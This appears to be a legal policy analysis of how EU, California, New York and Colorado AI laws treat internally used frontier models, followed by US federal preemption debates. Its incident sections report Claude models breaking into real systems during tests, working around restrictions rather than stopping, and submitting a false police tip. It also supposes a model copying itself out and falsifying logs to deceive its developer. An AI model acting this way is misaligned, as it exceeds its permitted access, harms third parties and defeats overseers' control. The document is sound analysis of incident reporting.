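| California's SB 53 | Training, internal use and deployment each start different duties | Covered, but with no public report on the model |
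| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Covered if any of this happens in New York |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Use of a tool in an important decision about a person | Not covered |

### Own use under the AI Act

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, "in the course of a commercial activity". "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union". "Putting into service" applies only to systems, so a general-purpose model comes under the Act only when its maker places it on the market.

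*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out several ways the Act could apply to a system used only inside the company that made it. If Orrin builds its model into a coding agent and gives the agent to engineers in a Paris office, it has supplied a system for its own use in the EU. It is also a deployer there because its staff use the agent. If the agent runs in California and only its research results go to Paris, the Act may still apply, since it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. If neither the agent nor its results reach the EU, none of these arguments works.

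Bringing the agent within the Act would by itself give Orrin few duties. AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Orrin would mainly have to support its staff's understanding of AI. The duties to evaluate the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents belong to providers of models with systemic risk. The main question is therefore whether Orrin can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone.

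One argument is that "commercial activity" includes use in the supplier's own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines nearly the same phrase that way. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and the reading would leave little difference between the Act's two triggers.

The better argument comes from the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, which makes four points about models used by their makers:

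- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

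Pistillo relies on the recital's sentence about building a model into a system. The exclusion for internal processes comes immediately after that sentence, but Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. That exclusion is the biggest obstacle to covering Orrin.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the use is essential to a product or service the company supplies to others or when it affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to settle customers' claims would probably meet the first condition. A company that used its own model to choose which employees to dismiss would meet the second.

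Orrin's research is harder to classify. If the model writes most of the code for Orrin's commercial chatbot, the Commission could call that use essential. Orrin could answer that the chatbot would keep running without the model, and that the research is for a product that does not exist yet.

The sentence about systemic risk could make this argument unnecessary. The word "always" may create an exception to the exclusion for internal processes, in which case Orrin's model is covered however Orrin uses it. Or it may only confirm that duties apply to the most powerful models once they are on the market. The first reading fits the text better, because the sentence comes right after the exclusion and gives the models' potential harm as its reason. But that reading relies on a recital, and the Act's articles define a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Commission's list of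 examples does not resolve the question.

### Research by a model and research on a model

One of the Act's two exemptions that mention research, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on a system or model before its maker releases it or puts it into service. The exemption protects Orrin while it trains and tests the model, but not once employees start using the finished system for ordinary work.

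Companies do not always separate testing from internal use. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of deploying several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training for "provisional internal use and evaluation". An engineer who uses an unfinished model to fix a real program and reports the model's mistakes is both testing and using it. The Act does not specify how much ordinary work a company can get from a model before testing becomes service.

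Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that also drafts contracts for Orrin's lawyers does not qualify, but a model that Orrin trained only to do AI research might, depending on what "scientific" means. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

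To separate scientific research from product research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which exempts scientific research from some duties. The regulation defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. This suggests classifying AI research by its scale and purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would count as scientific research, while finding ways to use the processors that train commercial models more efficiently would count as product research.

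Neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific but large, and a basic discovery about how networks learn may end up in a product the following year. Orrin could also cite the EU's data protection regulation, whose broad concept of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. But Orrin is using its model to design a commercial successor, which is product research in any ordinary sense. It would have a much better claim to be doing scientific research if it had built the model only to study how neural networks work.

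Pistillo concludes that the exemption is narrow but that it remains unclear whether the Act applies to internal use. Even if Orrin loses the argument about scientific research, it can still argue that it has never placed its model on the market.

Orrin's position would be clearer if it planned to sell the model in the EU. The European Commission would then expect Orrin to manage systemic risks from the main training run onwards, including during any internal use before release. But the Commission describes the notification duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so without a plan to release the model, Orrin could argue that it has nothing to notify. If Orrin decided to sell the model after a year of internal use, the Commission would learn of the model only then.

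### California's confidential summaries

Orrin becomes a frontier developer under California law when it starts training a frontier model, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" one. It therefore has to report critical safety incidents even if it never releases the model.

To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that giving access for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. Orrin can therefore send the model to an outside testing firm without publishing the transparency report that deployment requires.

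As a large developer, Orrin has further duties that do not depend on deployment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what its published safety framework must explain, including how the company:

- reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally"
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
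- protects the weights of unreleased models.

Orrin must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Orrin sets and gives the office in writing.

Orrin must summarise "any" assessments it makes, but the legislature did not specify which tests it must run or how often, and did not define "extensively". Orrin chooses its own approach, publishes it and must then follow it. A company with a framework that requires few assessments could have little to summarise. Halden does not have to send summaries because its revenue is too low for the upper tier.

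An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no more specific reason. In their letter opposing the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, which suggests that these were the concerns. They still objected after the change, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state.

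The final law exempts the summaries from California's public records act, and the emergency office must limit access to staff who need the information. Gluck describes internal-use assessments as part of the public transparency report. The law's wording partly supports this, because the report must summarise risk assessments made under the company's framework, and the framework covers internal use. But the legislature created a separate confidential route for these assessments, and the committee's account of the amendment supports the narrower reading, in which the public report leaves them out. If Orrin never releases a model, there is no transparency report in which to include these assessments.

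### New York and Colorado

New York's act treats internal risk in much the same way, but it can apply to a developer earlier. As Gluck describes it, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without first filing a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services. Orrin would have to file before training, even if it did not plan to release the model. But the statement contains little about safety. It lists the company's addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years.

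New York's geographical limit matters more for an internal model than for a public one. If Orrin trains and runs the model entirely in California, and only staff there use it, the New York act does not apply. If a team in a Manhattan office also uses it, the act might apply, because it covers models operating "in part" in the state.

New York also lets the department pass summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies. California's provision on sharing mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not these summaries.

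Colorado's exclusions depend on whether a tool is used to make decisions about people, not on how powerful the model is. The Colorado General Assembly excludes from its definition of "developer" anyone who develops and uses a decision tool "solely for research purposes", as long as the research does not use it in a consequential decision. A university could test a credit-scoring tool on old loan files without becoming a developer. It would lose this exclusion if it let the tool decide which real applicants got loans, even for a scientific trial.

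The Denver supermarket is exempt from a developer's duties under the separate exclusion for internal purposes, which lists use by affiliates as an example. A supermarket group could therefore probably share a hiring tool among its subsidiaries without becoming a developer, but each subsidiary that used it to select staff would be a deployer. Orrin's research model makes no decisions about applicants or borrowers, so the act does not cover it.

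### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's definition has four parts, and each requires more than a model behaving badly:

| Event | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results from it |
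| A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Deception is the only kind of incident a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. If Orrin's model copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a week without hurting anyone, the loss of control would not by itself be a critical safety incident, but Orrin might have to report the deception if the model had also falsified its activity logs to hide the copying.

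The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". According to Gluck, a loss of control is also reportable if it results in "loss of property", but the committee's summary of the final bill lists only death or bodily injury. The difference matters for cyberattacks, which often cost money without injuring anyone.

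New York uses the same definition, according to Gluck, but gives developers less time to report. The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which it defines as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
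|---|---|---|
| California | Any frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| California, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Any frontier developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after establishing that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
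| EU | The provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

### The incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

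On these facts, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the incidents under California's definition. One could call them a loss of control, but the disclosed facts include no death or bodily injury, and nothing close to the scale of a catastrophic risk. The finding of no concealment also makes the deception category less likely to apply. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which could mislead anyone who installed it, but the law covers only deception of the developer.

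If a model had deceived Anthropic during these tests, for example by falsifying logs, the exception for tests would not have applied. The exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and these tests invited the models to attack computers, not to mislead the people running the tests. Anthropic's finding on deception does not cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

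Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and an Indian Express report on Google's Gemini. If nobody was injured and the models did not deceive their developers, the intrusions alone did not require Meta or Google to file a report in California.

A later set of cases comes closer to the deception category. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This can subvert a developer's controls, but the legal category also requires deceptive techniques and materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that openly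 tries another route after a block does not clearly meet either condition. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was aimed at the police, not Anthropic. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may not have passed the compute threshold for a frontier model, in which case California only encourages reports. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Even for a critical safety incident, California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so slow detection would not by itself break the deadline.

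New York's reporting duty did not yet apply to any of these incidents. In the EU, a provider would have had to report an intrusion involving a systemic-risk model if the intrusion caused one of the listed kinds of harm, such as serious harm to property. If the model was already on the EU market, this duty would apply even if the intrusion happened during a test. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents in November, but that request does not show that either company had failed to report one.

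The public therefore seems to know about these incidents mainly because companies chose to disclose or confirm them. Some voluntary practices can become legal duties. A large developer in California must follow its published framework, so a promise in that framework to report near misses would be enforceable. California could also require such reports directly by adding unauthorised access to outside systems, whether or not anyone is injured, to its definition of a reportable incident. Laws against computer intrusion may also apply to the incidents, but they do not create a general duty to tell a safety regulator.

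### Whether internal models need the same scrutiny

The strongest reason to cover internal use is that a company's best model is often unreleased. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 report by the research group METR that put internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average. Inside the company, such a model may have access to training code, large amounts of computing power and the software that monitors it. A thief can also steal its weights before release.

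Using a model in AI research adds another risk, because a flawed model could influence the design or testing of its successor. The EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Pistillo argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to weaker technology and miss the more dangerous kind.

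The main objection to duties on internal use is that they could slow useful research. Safety researchers sometimes need to train a model to behave badly or see whether it can defeat its safeguards, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every successful attack in a sealed laboratory. That is a good reason to exempt controlled experiments, but a weak reason to exempt a model that thousands of employees use every day. California's reference to extensive internal use separates these cases roughly correctly, although the state should define the term. An exemption for testing should also depend on whether the test stays contained, since in the 2026 incidents Anthropic's models reached real systems from what was meant to be a simulation.

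The secrecy objection is stronger against publication than against reporting to the state. A detailed account of an unreleased model's abilities could help a competitor or an attacker, and an office that holds several companies' summaries is an attractive target. The trade groups supported their objection by quoting the governor's expert group, which had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But in that passage the expert group recommended warning the people who can fix a problem before telling a wider audience, which is a better argument for confidential reports than for no reports.

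Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a company's internal assessments are thorough or whether the state reads them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but the internal-use summaries remain confidential. The state could publish how many summaries it receives and how many lead to further questions without revealing anything about a particular model.

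Employees are the other likely source of information. California protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The legislature removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside tester who finds such a danger in an unreleased model. Gluck finds no whistleblower protection in New York's act.

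## Definitions that cancel state duties: federal preemption in the United States

Under the US constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A broad definition of AI extends duties to more companies when it appears in a state law that imposes them, but frees more companies from state duties when it appears in a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. Exceptions to such a federal law leave the state's duties in place.

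In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ban of this kind, and one of its definitions closely resembles the one in New York City's Local Law 144. Both cover statistical and AI tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score. The city uses its definition to require a bias audit, which the House ban would have stopped it from doing. To avoid the audit, an employer with a CV-scoring tool would have wanted the city's definition read as narrowly as possible and the federal one as broadly as possible.

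### The 2025 House moratorium

The House approved the ban 215 to 214 as part of a large budget bill, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The ban would have prevented state and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology "entered into interstate commerce". The definitions below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*.

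| Term | Wording | A state rule it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | A "software component of an information system" that implements AI and produces outputs from inputs | California's duties on frontier models |
| Artificial intelligence system | "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that uses AI "in whole or in part" | Safety rules for driverless cars |
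| Automated decision system | A process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" whose simplified output serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making" | Colorado's duties on lenders that score borrowers |

The first two terms depend on the 2021 federal definition of AI, but the third does not require AI. A logistic-regression credit score is derived from statistical modelling, so it would have qualified under the third term whether or not a court considered it AI.

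In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology notes that the definition also covers decisions as minor as scheduling a meeting. He thinks the ban would even have stopped a school board from forbidding students to write papers with a chatbot, because it applied to local government.

Colorado's 2026 act covers a program that rejects every applicant below a fixed grade. Such a program arguably falls outside all three federal terms, because someone can write its rule by hand without any data or statistics. If so, Colorado could still have enforced its duties against the simplest screening tools under the moratorium, but not against the most sophisticated ones.

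Shortly before the vote, the House added the words about interstate commerce and an exception for rules that carry a criminal penalty, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exception would have given states a strange incentive to impose criminal penalties, since a legislature could have kept a duty to publish a safety plan by making it a crime not to publish one.

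### Whether ordinary consumer and civil-rights law would have survived

States also apply many general laws to AI, such as bans on deceptive advertising and hiring discrimination. The moratorium's supporters and critics disagreed about whether it would have blocked these laws too.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in Hendrix's collection that it would not. He has criticised broad definitions of AI in laws that impose duties, because businesses cannot tell whether their tools are covered. Breadth worried him less here because he thought a court would only have to decide whether a state law singles out AI. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, also thought the House did not appear to intend to affect neutral laws.

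But the House wrote "otherwise regulating", not "singling out", and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out that a law can regulate something without targeting it. A speed limit, for example, regulates lorries even though it applies to every vehicle. On this reading, a general law against discrimination regulates a hiring tool, and the state can enforce it only if an exception applies.

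The main exception had three conditions joined by "and". A law had to:

- have the primary purpose and effect of removing obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures to help its adoption
- impose no substantive requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed them or a "generally applicable law" treated comparable technology in the same way
- impose no fee or bond, unless it was reasonable and treated comparable technology in the same way.

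A discrimination law easily meets the second and third conditions but fails the first, because no legislature passed it to promote AI. Venzke concludes that the exception may not have protected civil-rights, privacy and injury law. He notes that the House revised the clause but kept the "and" joining the conditions.

His reading follows the grammar, but it gives the words "generally applicable law" almost no effect, since hardly any general law has the primary purpose of helping AI. Courts try to avoid readings like that. General discrimination law would therefore probably have survived, though a company facing a lawsuit would have had a respectable argument to the contrary, and courts could have taken years to settle the question.

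Laws that mix general and AI-specific rules would have been at greater risk of being voided. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rates state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. It rates an Illinois amendment on AI in employment "likely", even though the amendment is part of the state's Human Rights Act, because it restricts employers' use of AI and requires them to disclose it. It rates a Texas privacy law "possible" because the law lets people opt out of automated profiling. It rates a California law on the state's own use of generative AI "unlikely" because the law does not seem to concern interstate commerce.

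Even a law that never mentions AI might not have counted as generally applicable. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds no settled meaning for the phrase in this context. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, bans copying a performer's voice without permission by any technological means, but legislators passed it because AI had made such copying easy. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports also sees a problem with the requirement to treat comparable technology equally, because some abuses, such as realistic deepfakes, have no close equivalent without AI for a court to compare them with.

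The ban also threatened laws that many of its Republican supporters liked. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) argues that software for checking users' ages or flagging harmful content is an automated decision system, so the ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that require social media companies to use it. This argument is too broad for laws that let companies choose how to check ages, but a law setting accuracy standards for age-estimation software would have regulated the software directly.

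### How the Senate removed it

The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget. The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernising federal computer systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California called it a "necessary term and condition" of that spending. The Senate's negotiators threatened states' funding instead. Their June text would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, according to Haykel. By the time of the vote, the penalty had become exclusion from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

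Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a critic of the ban, then negotiated a compromise with its main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas. The compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's name and likeness. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the exemptions only clarified the existing exception for general laws.

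However, an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, objected that states would have to prove that their child-safety laws met this test. The coalition had a good point, because a law on child safety online targets recommendation algorithms and so burdens them more than most other software. The test could therefore have removed much of the protection that the exemptions gave state laws.

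Blackburn withdrew her support, citing "problems with the language", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. She and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington sponsored an amendment to delete the ban, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin is little evidence of how senators view preemption in general. Cantwell herself said that the vote would allow work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

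### From an executive order to the bills of 2026

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) also describes a draft executive order that would create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In December Trump signed an order creating the task force. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the administration considered too burdensome, and asked for a legislative proposal.

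An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so a company that stopped complying with California's rules because of the order would still have violated them. The administration could sue states, attach conditions to some federal money and ask Congress for a statute. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling on Congress to preempt state rules on "AI development". That phrase covers less than the House's three kinds of technology, because an employer that scores applicants with a finished tool is not developing AI in the ordinary sense.

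Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used similar wording in a draft they released on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also impose federal duties on large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

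By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for stronger federal safeguards. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. California's law on frontier models remained in force, and New York and Colorado were preparing to apply theirs from 1 January 2027.

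### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Without a federal statute, a company that wants to avoid a state AI law has to challenge it in court, usually on constitutional grounds. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 act, which had not yet taken effect. Colorado replaced the act in May, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

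The suspension had made little difference in Colorado by then, since the old act never applied and the new one does not apply until January. The suspension would matter much more if it continued into 2027. The state's attorney general then adopted detailed rules in November, which suggests the state expects to enforce the new act.

Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law unless its replacement harms the challenger in much the same way. That would be hard for xAI to show because the new act has no duty of reasonable care, and its exclusion for general chatbots could cover xAI's chatbot, Grok.

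In July, two months after the repeal, the Trump administration published a proposal against state AI laws that still mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

A court challenge to a state law may settle little. In a second suit, filed in July 2026, xAI argued that a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake intimate images violated freedom of speech. The judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. A win would have removed only Minnesota's law, while a single federal definition can remove duties in all 50 states.

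### Two preemption clauses applied to the same duties

The 2025 moratorium and the June 2026 draft would have very different effects on state law:

| State duty | 2025 House moratorium | June 2026 House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Blocked | Probably blocked, with some federal duties in return |
| Employers in Colorado tell applicants about a decision tool, explain rejections and offer human review | Blocked, except perhaps for tools with hand-written rules | Survives |
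| Employers in New York City have hiring tools audited for bias | Blocked | Survives |
| Employers must not discriminate, whatever tools they use | Probably survives | Survives |

The moratorium would clearly have blocked the frontier laws. They regulate AI models by requiring documents, and Bullock thinks a court would probably not consider California's law generally applicable, because it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. The exception for criminal penalties would not have covered them either, since the penalties in California and New York are civil.

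The June draft leaves more room for argument. California could argue that a report due when a company releases a model concerns deployment, not development. It could argue the same about the confidential summaries that Orrin, the hypothetical company with an unreleased research model, must send to the state, because they cover internal use. But Orrin uses that model to design its successor, so the same work is both use and development. A court might also conclude that the law as a whole targets development, because it applies only to companies that train very large models.

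The June draft would leave Colorado's duties on employers in place because they depend on how someone uses a tool. Dunmore, which sells the hiring tool, must also give its customers documents on training data and known limits. This requirement is closer to regulating development, but Dunmore builds on another company's model, and Colorado's act applies because the tool influences hiring decisions.

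The draft could still leave some developers with no duties. According to Law360, its ban on state laws covers the development of AI models in general, but its new federal duties apply only to large developers. Halden, the laboratory with $3 billion from investors, has $20 million in revenue. If Congress defined "large" by revenue, as California does, Halden would lose its state duty to report critical safety incidents without gaining a federal one.

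### One national definition or many

The best argument for a single definition is that companies sell AI across state lines. A company like Dunmore has to check its hiring tool against different tests of influence in Colorado, California and New York City. During the House debate, Representative Laurel Lee of Florida said that large companies could afford to navigate a patchwork of laws but small innovative ones could not. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending in the United States in May 2025. Brookman thinks the fear of having to comply with dozens of state laws is exaggerated. The laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes or self-driving cars, so a developer may not have to comply with any of them.

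State laws differ most on decision tools. For frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois already use the same compute and revenue thresholds, without instruction from Congress. The June draft would therefore preempt the frontier laws, on which states mostly agree, while leaving the laws on decision tools in place. Its sponsors would need a justification other than inconsistency among state laws. A reasonable one is that a developer trains a model once for the whole country, and a danger such as help with a biological weapon is not confined to one state. Hiring and lending, by contrast, happen in a particular place, under employment and consumer laws that already vary by state.

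Supporters of state variation say states can respond faster. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* makes this argument, citing rules on algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls. The record on definitions supports them. Colorado rewrote its definitions within two years, while Congress hasn't changed its 2021 definition of AI, which doesn't mention generated content. States can also try different tests, such as New York's original clause on distilled models, and a poor choice then affects only one state.

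Congress could get most of the benefit of uniformity without banning state laws by defining terms such as "frontier model" and "training compute" and letting states add duties that use them. If it does want to replace state duties, the federal law should impose duties on at least the companies it frees from state ones. The definition that determines which state laws are void must therefore match the one that determines who has federal duties. The 2025 moratorium defined which state laws would be void but not who would have duties instead.
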